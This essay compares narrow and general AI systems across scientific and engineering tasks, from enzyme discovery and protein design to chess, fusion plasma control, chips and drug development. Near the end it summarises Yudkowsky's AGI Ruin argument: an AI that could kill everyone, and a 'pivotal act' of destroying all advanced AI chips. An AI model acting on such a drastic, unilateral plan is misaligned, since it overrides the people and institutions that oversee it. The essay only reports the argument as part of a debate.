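When each test takes months, choosing experiments well can save more time than predicting results quickly. Suppose one of 64 genes causes a disease and each experiment takes a month. Testing one gene at a time takes about 32 months on average. If researchers can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining genes, they need only six months. Real experiments are rarely this clear, and designing them takes knowledge of the biology, the equipment and what other laboratories have already tried. Much of that knowledge exists as text, which should favour general models.

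The most publicised example is an enzyme system that Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system now used to edit genes, as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. Anthropic set Claude to look for other oddities. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA sequence database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months to do this work.

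One agent noticed short repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART. Human scientists did the laboratory work, and the company says its first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR. Nobody knows what ART does. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the paper.

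How much of this was new is disputed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims only that Claude was the first to recognise the wider system, and a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable one. A biologist at the University of Copenhagen then said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

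Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the biologist, Mestre, said his team had studied ART and related molecules for four years without publishing its findings, and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude hadn't trained on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to users' conversations.

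Outsiders can't check either account without records that only Anthropic holds. If the company is right, the Copenhagen team's four years of work support Claude's choice, since experts also thought the system worth studying. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the agents found what an expert had already pointed out. Either way, we can't judge how often Claude chooses well from a single find with no known function.

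In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic reports that two of its models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs were hits, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. At a 20% hit rate, finding one hit takes about five tests, so by the cost formula even a fairly expensive laboratory test becomes affordable. These are the company's own results, mostly on well-studied targets, and a protein that binds its target must still pass the rest of the drug tests.

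In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, a review that has not been peer reviewed, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) consider what it would take for each result to shape the next hypothesis. A biomedical system has to reason over days to months and learn from results that are few, late and noisy, unlike a system that searches for proofs or programs. Several AI systems have produced hypotheses that laboratories confirmed, but the evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to result and back, is still often anecdotal. Zitnik and colleagues describe an arrangement in which scientists choose the experiments, while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses and records which results bear on each one.

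Narrow systems can also propose hypotheses. One picked TNIK, which according to Xu nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, and that choice has got further in human trials than any hypothesis from a general model described here. The developers are combining the two kinds of system. Isomorphic Labs pairs its prediction models with agents that reason about biology, and Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, released a "co-scientist" in May that uses several copies of Gemini to propose and criticise hypotheses.

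## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Developers now combine narrow and general systems so often that it can be hard to say which kind has won. The table below gives the best available answer for each task. A system "won first" if it was the first AI to reach a high human standard or to beat the best earlier method.

| Task | Cost of a check | Faithful simulator | Measurement archive | Closed task | Won first | Leads in late 2026 |
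|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | almost nothing | yes, exact | not needed | yes | narrow | narrow |
| ARC-AGI-3 | almost nothing, but extra actions lower the score | yes, but hidden from the player | none | no | general | general |
| Formal proof | minutes, once the proof is in Lean | yes, exact | Mathlib and the mathematical literature | yes | narrow | general |
| Matrix multiplication | almost nothing | yes, exact | not needed | yes | narrow | general, by writing search programs |
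| Contest programming | seconds, with few submissions | yes | past problems and solutions | yes | general | general |
| Protein structure | months to years | no | 170,000 structures, billions of sequences | nearly | narrow | narrow |
| Weather | nothing extra, but a wait of days | good but not exact | decades of hourly maps | nearly | narrow | narrow, alongside physical models |
| Winograd schemas | almost nothing | no | a few hundred schemas, plus general text | yes | narrow | probably general |
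| Translation | little for automatic scores, more for human judges | no | large, in text | mostly | narrow | general |
| Medical and financial questions | almost nothing with an answer key, expert time without one | no | large, in text | exam questions only | narrow | general |
| Ageing, from molecular measurements | almost nothing where ages are on record | no | health records and molecular samples | yes | narrow | narrow |
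| Stable crystals | a slow calculation, then laboratory work | approximate | known crystals and computed energies | yes | narrow | narrow |
| Drugs that help patients | years and hundreds of millions of dollars | no | small | no | neither | neither |

Some of these entries are weaker evidence than others. The comparisons for translation and medicine date from 2023 to 2025. In weather forecasting, narrow systems lead because general models don't compete, since a global forecast is far too long for them to write out. Several of the narrow systems that won on language tasks are language models that developers trained further on one subject, so they had broad training too.

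Four rules might explain the pattern:

- Cheap checks mean that narrow systems win.
- Cheap checks mean that AI of some kind wins early.
- Narrow systems keep their lead on closed tasks with dense data that are not text.
- Broad knowledge means that general models win.

### What cheap checks predict

Quick checking is a poor predictor of where narrow systems lead. A check takes minutes at most in board games, ARC-AGI-3, formal proof, matrix multiplication, contest programming, Winograd schemas and exam questions. Of these seven, narrow systems still lead only in board games. They also lead in protein structure, where checking a single prediction can take years.

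If an archive counts as an easy way to check answers, then proteins, weather and crystals support the rule. But the text that general models learn from would count too, so the rule couldn't be used to predict which kind of system should win.

Easy verification more plausibly helps some kind of AI, narrow or general, to succeed early, but it is a poor guide to when that will happen. Go took 19 years longer than chess, AI took seven years to first score 90% on Winograd schemas, and AlphaProof still failed on most combinatorics problems. AI succeeded at predicting protein structure, which is slow to check in the laboratory, before it succeeded at any of the Olympiads.

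Wei expects any solvable problem with all five of the properties he lists to be solved within "the next few years". The word "solvable" makes this prediction hard to refute, because a problem that remains unsolved might have no solution.

The table better supports the converse, since AI has won none of these tasks without either a fast check or a large archive to learn from. But only one row, drugs that help patients, lacks both. GNoME's crystals would be a second if the goal were useful materials instead of stable ones.

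### Dense numbers and broad knowledge

General models lead on theorems, contest problems and exam questions, which are all closed tasks, so being closed isn't enough for a task to keep a narrow system ahead. Protein structures and weather maps differ because they consist of large amounts of numerical data that hardly anyone has described in words.

In a direct test on proteins, *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asked four leading chat models to write out the coordinates of proteins of up to 300 residues, without tools. The results were scored by TM-score, where 1 is a perfect match. The chat models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224, while chains laid out at random averaged 0.138 to 0.149. ESMFold, a specialist model that also works from a single sequence, averaged between 0.76 and 0.91 on the three larger collections from which the test proteins were drawn.

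The chat models got these scores without special training, so the scores don't show what a general model could learn. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, to write structures as strings of symbols, which specialist software turned into coordinates. The trained model averaged between 0.57 and 0.80 on the same collections.

General models do better at reading a protein's sequence, which is a string of letters, than at placing its atoms in space. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon without tools. In one test, they took 20 kinases, a family of enzymes, and replaced one amino acid that each needs to work. All three models called every original kinase active and every altered one inactive. To check whether the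 Claude models were merely reacting to any change, the researchers made 58 similar replacements at positions with no known function, in kinases and other enzymes. Both models called all 58 proteins active.

The same study had the three models name pairs of distant residues that touch in the folded shapes of 12 proteins, none with a close match among structures released before June 2026. The models were right 19% to 37% of the time, compared with 8% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 2% by chance. Mungall and Joachimiak didn't run any specialist models for comparison, but they cite a benchmark in which general models ranked protein variants. The best of them beat most predictors that work from sequence alone and lost to the leading specialist. So the specialists are still ahead, but their lead on some protein tasks may not last.

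*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a single-author review of 186 papers, finds that specialised systems are also ahead on tables, graphs and time series. With tables, language models have an advantage when only a handful of labelled examples exist, because general knowledge can substitute for data, but they lose this advantage as examples accumulate.

In one experiment covered by the review, Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three forecasting systems built around them. The reduced systems did as well or better in most comparisons. Shuffling the past values barely changed the original systems' forecasts, though the order of those values should matter a great deal. Many of the reviewed papers tested models that are now several generations old, so the review is better evidence of how hard it is to turn such data into text than of what the best models can do today.

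Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. The 4 × 4 problem is closed, and its data are a table of 4,096 numbers with no text, yet AlphaEvolve overtook AlphaTensor. Chess also fits awkwardly. Its data are hardly dense, since a position can be written on one line of text, but narrow systems have led in chess longer than in any other task in the table.

The rule that broad knowledge favours general models fits translation, common sense and medical questions well. It also helps to explain research mathematics, where knowing the literature improves a model's guesses. But RoBERTa, with narrow training on pronoun problems, was the first system to score 90% on Winograd schemas. A narrow system also picked TNIK as a drug target, though such a choice can draw on much of biology. Jev, a model for choosing among a fixed set of answers, may be another exception. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose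 LLMs* (2026) reports that Jev had the highest accuracy of the models tested on MMLU-Redux and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice questions that cover academic subjects and school science. RoBERTa was also trained broadly on text, which suggests a narrower version of the rule, in which the training has to be broad but the finished system doesn't.

The rule can also become circular if we decide that a task needed broad knowledge only after a general model has won. It would be safer to ask beforehand how much an expert would gain from a good library. A translator would gain a lot, and someone predicting tomorrow's air pressure from today's map would gain very little.

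### When a general model calls or builds a narrow system

AlphaEvolve's result in matrix multiplication is a win for general models only in the sense that Gemini improved the program that did the searching. Rezaee calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from replacement. A language model can direct a specialised system well without being able to do that system's calculations.

The difference is very large in chess. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), the paper behind the Princeton hybrid Queen, estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same Lichess scale. But a general model can also write a chess engine. In *Sable 1.6* (2026), a post on a computer chess forum, Hogarth describes an engine that Claude wrote in about a week under his direction. He says Claude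 suggested most of the technical ideas, while he ran the self-play training on his home computer and decided which changes to keep.

Hogarth's own estimate, based on games against engines of known strength, is that Sable rates about 3200 on a scale for chess engines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating as 3652 in April 2026, on a related list with slower games. These figures don't convert exactly to Lichess ratings. Still, Claude apparently helped build a much stronger chess player than any general model is by itself.

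The approach also works without training a new network. Murphy (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describes a Google DeepMind method in which a language model turns a game's written rules and some sample play into a simulator, and a tree search then picks the moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the experiment with Connect Four. The simulator and search won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing its own moves. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total model fees.

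Four entries in the table depend on whether this kind of help counts:

| Task | General model by itself | General model with narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | far below the best engines | as strong as Stockfish, by running it |
| Protein structure | barely better than a random chain | as accurate as the public specialist it runs |
| Weather | can't practically write out a global forecast | as accurate as GraphCast, by running it |
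| Matrix multiplication | no comparable result | ahead of AlphaTensor |

The distinction matters less elsewhere. OpenAI's model reached Olympiad gold without tools, and in contest programming, writing a program is the task itself.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) has a formula for how well a general model uses a specialist:

*G* = (*S* − *B*) / (*R* − *B*)

*B* is the general model's score by itself, *R* is the specialist's score, and *S* is the general model's score when it can use the specialist. If *B* is 40, *R* is 80 and *S* is 70, the general model has closed three-quarters of the gap, so *G* is 0.75. The formula applies only where the specialist is better than the general model. In one of the paper's tests the specialist isn't better, and the right decision is not to use it. A high *G* doesn't show that the general model understands the task, because a model that passes every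 question to the specialist would score 1.

Some hybrids join the two kinds of system in one network. In the main version of Calpha, the chat model determines when to fold a protein, and a specialist component builds the structure from the chat model's internal representation of the sequence. Its average scores ranged from 0.635 to 0.900. When Liu and colleagues compared it with a version that bypassed the chat model, they found no clear difference for proteins of 100 to 299 residues, and the simpler version did better on those of 300 to 600. Users can talk to Calpha in ordinary language, but so far this hasn't made its structures more accurate, so Calpha doesn't change the protein entry.

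### Timing, selection and investment

The table might reflect dates more than the nature of the tasks. Narrow systems won these contests partly because they had no general systems to compete with. No strong general model existed when Deep Blue and AlphaGo won, and GPT-3 appeared only in 2020, the same year AlphaFold 2 succeeded at CASP14.

Timing alone doesn't explain why general models overtook narrow systems so quickly in mathematics but not in chess, since they had been available for just as long in both cases. If timing were the only factor, general models would eventually catch up everywhere. They took a year to do so in Olympiad mathematics, and their chess is improving quickly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reported in December that o3 was the only model it tested that could beat the average Chess.com player, whose rating is just 611. Ten months later, Bhaskar and colleagues rated two general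 models above 2000. The scales and conditions differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large rise.

The choice of tests also distorts the record, as it does in Wei's evidence from benchmarks. Some benchmark designers deliberately leave out tasks that are hard to check. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), which draws on Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents doing computer work, advises rejecting any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". It says that a program must check the results and should run hundreds of times without failing.

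Tasks that are easy to check make good tests, but relying on them can create a false pattern. Suppose there are 100 tasks that are easy to check and 100 that aren't, and AI succeeds at half of each. If benchmarks cover 80 of the easy-to-check tasks and 10 of the others, they will record 40 successes on the first group and only 5 on the second. Comparing success rates would avoid this mistake, but 10 tasks are too few for a good estimate. The uneven coverage weakens the evidence that easy checking leads to early wins. It has less effect on comparisons between narrow and general systems, because researchers usually test both on the same tasks.

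A lack of investment could explain the chess entry in particular. Even Epoch AI, which has its own set of chess puzzles, describes the "broader significance of chess" as low, and few laboratories have tried to train a general model to engine strength. It is unclear how much such an effort would achieve. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model, reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. But Bhaskar and colleagues say that earlier attempts to train language models further on chess had produced only modest players, which is partly why they attached a chess engine's network to their language model. A language model that can only play chess after such training has also become a narrow system.

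Specialised training can weaken a model's other skills. After protein training, Calpha's chat model scored 70.3% on 350 general exam questions, down from 77.4%. Only a quarter of its language training at that stage was general text and reasoning, so a larger share might have prevented some of the loss.

Given their argument from limited capacity, Goldfeder and colleagues would expect such a loss. They see no conflict between that argument and the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They argue that a future system might need less built-in biology than AlphaFold and still benefit from training only on proteins.

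If narrow systems lead because few people have invested in general ones, a general model with AlphaFold's training data and similar computing power should get close to AlphaFold, whereas it should stay well behind if the obstacle is capacity. Rezaee proposes a related experiment that would change only the form in which a model receives the same information.

Narrow systems may lead in chess because self-play takes so little computing, because engines had a head start of decades, because nobody needs a general model to play that well, or because general models have to spread their capacity over other tasks. The existing cases are consistent with all four explanations, so they can't show which are correct.

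### A restated hypothesis

The cases support a more modest hypothesis than the original:

AI tends to succeed first on tasks where it can learn from plenty of accurate feedback, whether from an exact check, a simulator or an archive of known answers. Narrow systems lead on those tasks as long as success depends on practice or data that general models haven't had. General models take the lead when knowledge from text makes their guesses good enough, or when they can write the narrow program themselves.

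This drops the claim that cheap checks favour narrow systems in particular. To keep the hypothesis from becoming circular, we have to judge what practice and data a general model has had from its training, and not from whether it won. Some possible results would count against it:

- A chat model with no tools and no special training on protein structures predicts new ones as accurately as the specialists do.
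- A general model gets as much chess practice as AlphaZero, or trains on AlphaFold's data, with similar computing, and still falls far short. Lack of practice or data would then be a poor explanation of the narrow lead, and limited capacity a better one.
- Drugs designed by AI succeed clearly more often in phase II than conventional drugs for the same targets, while there is still no quick check or large archive for whether a drug helps patients.

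## Which transformative tasks narrow systems could cover

According to the restated hypothesis, narrow systems lead where success depends on practice or data that general models haven't had. That describes predicting a storm or a protein's shape, but the changes people most hope for from AI, such as new medicines and abundant energy, involve much larger tasks. Four questions help to tell whether a narrow system could cover one:

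1. Can somebody write the goal as a score?
2. Is there a cheap check, a faithful simulator or a measurement archive?
3. Is the task closed, so that the input contains all the case-specific information?
4. Can people use the result without further broad judgement?

Without a score and some source of feedback, a system has little to train on. If the task isn't closed, a narrow system can't find out what is missing. If using the result takes a lot of judgement, the system has done a useful part of the job, but someone else still has to do the rest.

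If all four answers are favourable, a narrow system can do the task, but a general one may still do it better. Proving a theorem already stated in Lean gets four favourable answers, yet general models lead at it. To judge which kind of system would do best, we also have to ask whether general models lack the relevant practice or data, and whether they could write the narrow program themselves.

| Task | Score? | Check, simulator or archive? | Closed? | Usable without broad judgement? | Can a narrow system do it? | Would it be the best? |
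|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein and enzyme design | yes | archive, plus laboratory tests | nearly | as a component | yes for binding, less clear for enzymes | probably, for now |
| New medicines | only after long trials | not for benefit to patients | no | no | early steps | at predicting structures |
| Fusion plasma control | yes | good simulator | nearly | yes, once operators choose a plasma | yes | probably |
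| Chip design | yes for layout | accurate but slow software | layout only | layout only | layout | disputed for layout, no for the whole |
| Formally verified software | yes, with a specification | exact proof checker | yes, with a specification | only if the specification is right | the proofs | probably not |
| AI research | for some parts | from seconds to months | no | no | some parts | no |
| Running a company | profit, but late | no | no | no | some parts | no |
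| Public policy | no agreed score | no | no | no | forecasts | no |

The evidence is strongest for fusion, where researchers have tested narrow systems on real machines. The verdicts on companies and public policy rest mostly on the fact that narrow systems have nothing to practise on in those areas.

### Holding a plasma in place

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine for fusing atomic nuclei to release energy. It uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. The plasma's shape affects how well it keeps its heat, and some of the most useful shapes are unstable. Engineers usually control the plasma with several separate controllers and have to redo much of the control design whenever they want a new shape.

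Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these with one neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. A designer first combined the targets, such as the plasma's current and outline, into a score. The network then trained in a simulator that solves equations for the plasma and the magnetic coils. It went on to run the real machine without further adjustment, setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

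In the basic test, the team thought a reasonable target was an error within 5 kiloamperes for the current and 2 centimetres for the outline. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think conventional controllers could probably have done this too, but only after extensive engineering.

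The simulator wasn't exact, so the researchers varied uncertain properties of the plasma during practice to keep the network from relying on any single value. They also stopped a practice run whenever it entered conditions they knew the simulator represented badly, and the network learned to avoid those conditions. A drug company can't avoid poorly simulated conditions this way, because it can't restrict a medicine to the parts of the body it knows how to simulate.

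The method has since worked on other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that controllers on an American tokamak reached their targets from the first discharge, without extra tuning. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes precise shaping on TCV with a related approach, but lists routine operation as future work.

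Starting up a plasma is harder than holding one. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a single controller for a range of start-ups on EAST, a Chinese tokamak, though so far only in simulation (*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*). The plasma begins small, touching the inner wall, and must detach from it and settle into what physicists call a diverted shape. In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller reached that shape 86% of the time and still held it at the end of the 1.2-second run 58% of the time. For the highest target currents, it lasted to the end in only 28% of scenarios. The researchers believe that no controller could reach many of those targets without extra heating.

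Their scoring method shows how much thought can go into writing a goal as a number. Each target *k* gets a score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1, and the combined score is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ, with *w*ₖ = exp(−5*r*ₖ) / Σ exp(−5*r*ⱼ).

If the plasma scores 0.9 on one target and 0.3 on another, a plain average gives 0.6, while this formula gives about 0.33. The network therefore gains most by improving its lowest score. The team also had to add a bonus for reaching the diverted shape, since the network could otherwise score well by holding the easy early plasma. With the bonus, it stretched the plasma much faster than the targets asked. Adishchev and colleagues argue that this makes the transition smoother, but the bonus also meant that the network lost less by briefly missing the other targets.

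A narrow controller is probably the best choice here because a chat model can't read the sensors, reason about them and write out 19 voltages in a ten-thousandth of a second. A chat model could write the code that trains a controller, but a narrow network would still run the machine.

Controlling the plasma is only part of building a power station. Google DeepMind (2025) is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which aims to make its tokamak, SPARC, the first to produce more fusion power than it takes to sustain the reaction. If SPARC succeeds, people will still have to design a plant around such a machine, get permission to build it and sell its electricity at a competitive price.

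### Chips and verified software

Chip designers can check a design accurately on a computer before it is made, which should suit narrow systems. One step, placing the large blocks of circuitry, is a lot like a board game. Google's AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system from 2021, places one block at a time and gets a score based mainly on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. The score is a proxy for the finished chip's speed and power use, which only much slower software can work out.

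Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips, but outside researchers reported in 2023 that older methods often did as well or better. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of automated chip design, cites a reply by two of AlphaChip's developers, Goldie and Mirhoseini. They call the scepticism unfounded, mainly because the critics skipped the system's preliminary training and gave it too little computing power. So a narrow system can do chip placement, but it is unclear whether it is the best method.

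General models now attempt whole chip designs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent built on frontier models that turned a 219-word list of requirements into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The paper compares the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel chip from 2011. This is the company's own report about a layout file, and a far larger modern chip would be a harder test. But a block-placing system couldn't have started from requirements written in English.

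In other projects, people supply the broad judgement. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes one such project, the design of a processor. A human set the goals, suggested directions such as running several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop. Language-model agents did the detailed design and verification, and measured the processor's performance on a reprogrammable chip.

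Formally verified software comes with a proof that it does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers reported in 2009 that writing and proving about 8,700 lines of code had taken roughly 20 person-years. If AI made such proofs routine, whole classes of security flaws could disappear. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a national programme in which AI tools would rewrite existing software in a form that people can verify.

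A narrow prover like AlphaProof could do much of the work of proving that programs meet their specifications. General models would probably do it better, since they have overtaken dedicated provers on research mathematics, and they can also write the program and help draft the specification. Neither kind of system can tell from the proof alone whether the specification is right. Suppose a bank proves that its payment program meets a specification that doesn't forbid spending the same money twice. The proof is valid, but the bank can still lose money until someone who understands payments notices the omission.

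### Proteins and medicines

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The designer starts with a function and looks for a sequence that folds into a suitable shape. Narrow systems learn to do this from the same archive as AlphaFold. In 2023, RFdiffusion's developers reported that 19% of the narrow system's designs bound to their targets in the laboratory. Anthropic's figure for designs by its general models is similar, at more than 20%, but the targets and tests differed, so the two figures can't be used to judge which kind of system is better.

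Narrow systems may still have an advantage with proteins. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that smaller models are beating larger ones in molecular biology, and gives the example of MSA Pairformer, a protein model with 111 million parameters. The advantage probably comes more from the training data than from the models' size, as with the small models of ageing.

Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only bind a molecule, because they must also speed up a chemical reaction. A design can have the right shape and still do almost nothing, and there is much less data on reaction speeds than on structures. For medicines, early feedback is an even weaker guide, since only clinical trials show whether patients benefit. Narrow systems can cover the early steps of drug development but not the most expensive ones.

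### Research, companies and governments

A narrow system could cover some tasks in AI research, such as making training code run faster without changing its results. Deciding what to try next is harder to cover, because some ideas can be judged only by a large training run, and a laboratory can't afford many of those.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discuss this limit in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). AI systems that could do all the thinking in AI research might improve themselves in a loop. But Erdil and Barnett expect thinking and experiments to be complements, so a shortage of one would limit what the other can achieve. Progress would then soon depend on getting more chips for experiments. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of how strong this effect is in AI research, and their nearest evidence is a study of labour and machinery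 in American factories.

A company can be scored by its profits, but these can arrive years after the decision that caused them, and they depend on what competitors did in the meantime. Nobody can rerun last year with a different product to compare the results. Narrow systems are better suited to some parts of a company. Google could test a formula for assigning jobs to machines by replaying its old workloads, so a narrow program was enough for that task, but there is no similar way to test whether to build the data centre.

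In public policy, people disagree about how to score outcomes. A tax change may raise both output and inequality, and no measurement can settle how much extra inequality is acceptable for a given gain in output. Even factual questions can stay open for decades. Erdil and Barnett estimate that spending on research and development (R&D) accounts for about half the growth in US *total factor productivity*, the output growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain. Some influential economic models assume that R&D spending accounts for all of it. Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole economy to find out which is right.

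Narrow systems can improve the forecasts that governments rely on. DeepMind's hurricane model can help predict where a storm will land, but an official deciding whether to order an evacuation must also consider how many people will comply, which hospitals can't move their patients, and whether a false alarm would make people ignore the next warning.

### How much faster the whole becomes

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and a narrow system makes 30 days' worth of the work 1,000 times as fast. That work now takes about 43 minutes, but the other 70 days remain, so the project runs only 1.43 times as fast. In general, if a system speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole speeds up by

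1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of the work affected | Speed-up of that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 times | 1.18 times |
| 30% | 1,000 times | 1.43 times |
| 60% | 2 times | 1.43 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |

A modest tool that helps with 60% of a job is therefore worth as much as a spectacular one that helps with 30%. General models can help with more of the steps in a job, an advantage that single-task comparisons don't capture.

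AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This implies that the operation took up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. In drug development, by Paul and colleagues' estimates, making everything before phase I instantaneous would speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1.7.

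Erdil and Barnett make a similar point about medical scientists. They took 14 tasks from an official survey of the occupation and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The others include handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and running laboratory equipment. If all 14 tasks took the same time and AI did the six reasoning tasks instantly, a scientist would work 1.75 times as fast. They also observe that software libraries and laboratory machines have automated large parts of research over the years without dramatically accelerating it. The formula predicts this, but it would also happen if discoveries were getting harder to make.

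The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, which isn't always true. A system that chose better drug targets would save money and years by reducing the number of failed trials, even if no single trial ran faster. A system that made many poor suggestions could slow a project down, because somebody has to test them.

### How scientists use the two kinds of system

The largest body of evidence on how scientists divide work between narrow and general systems comes from Google. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions, publication records for more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of over 600 scientists, all sorted by scientific task.

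Scientists used the two kinds of system for mostly different tasks. They used the general model for analysis, programming and writing, and the specialised ones for predictions, generating data and classification within a field. In the survey, scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of system are *complements*, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. The division of labour is consistent with this, but scientists would also divide the work this way if general models weren't yet good enough at the specialised tasks. In that case, the overlap would grow as general models improved.

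Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which went back into research. For a 40-hour week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and Google has an interest in the answer.

The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying AI output, and a drift towards safer questions. We would expect such a backlog when AI speeds up the thinking but not the experiments.

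Codreanu and colleagues' results suggest that general agents will need specialised models, at least for now. But in *Gemini for Science*, which introduces a set of general agents, Google executives Kohli and Matias write that a new era of discovery "won't come from narrow, specialized models, but general agents".

### Can human experts supply the breadth?

Aguirre argues that humanity can have "(almost) everything" it wants from AI without building systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI. His main argument is that people already provide the breadth. Physics already has physicists, so it needs AI to give them better instruments. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer this way, but accepts the delay because he thinks uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic.

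Besides narrow systems, Tool AI includes general models that aren't very autonomous or don't exceed human ability, and combinations of several systems under human supervision. Aguirre also suggests training a model broadly with half of its computing budget and spending the other half on a few specialised skills. So his position could be right even if strictly narrow systems covered only a small part of what people want.

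In several successful cases, human experts supply the breadth that narrow systems lack. Hurricane forecasters decide how far to trust DeepMind's model, and biologists decide which AlphaFold predictions to test in experiments. For the drug candidate rentosertib, researchers used narrow tools to find a target and design a molecule, then planned and ran the trials themselves.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case that points the other way. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two based on his reading and decades of experience, and Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on a general model, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is suggestive, but the drugs also have to work in patients, and the sample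 is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs work in the cells, assigning the drugs at random would put both in Co-Scientist's group 30% of the time.

How much is lost by relying on experts probably depends on what slows the work down. In drug development, the trials take years, so a team that needs an extra month to choose a molecule loses little. In mathematics and programming, thinking is most of the work, and waiting for a person would remove most of the gain. OpenAI's agents couldn't have reached their Navier–Stokes proof within days if an expert had needed to approve every step. Some tasks, such as driving, leave no time to consult an expert. Aguirre himself notes that driving looks narrow but needs extensive knowledge of the world to be safe.

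The supply of experts is another problem, and AI could make it worse. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that people become experts by doing routine work. If AI takes over the routine work, fewer juniors will learn enough to check that work later. Narrow systems would have this effect too, but they automate fewer kinds of routine work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks somebody will eventually build an AI capable of killing everyone, so the task that matters is preventing this everywhere. He calls an action that would do so a *pivotal act*, and his deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's advanced AI chips. He argues that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could carry out such an act, and that useful but limited tools would leave other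 developers free to cause the disaster.

Part of this argument resembles the hypothesis about cheap checks. Yudkowsky says there is no known case in which developers could train a system through millions of cheap, safe attempts and then use that skill to save the world. Applying the four questions to the task of stopping every dangerous project gives the same answer. A narrow system couldn't learn to do it because there is no simulator, no archive and no room for failed attempts.

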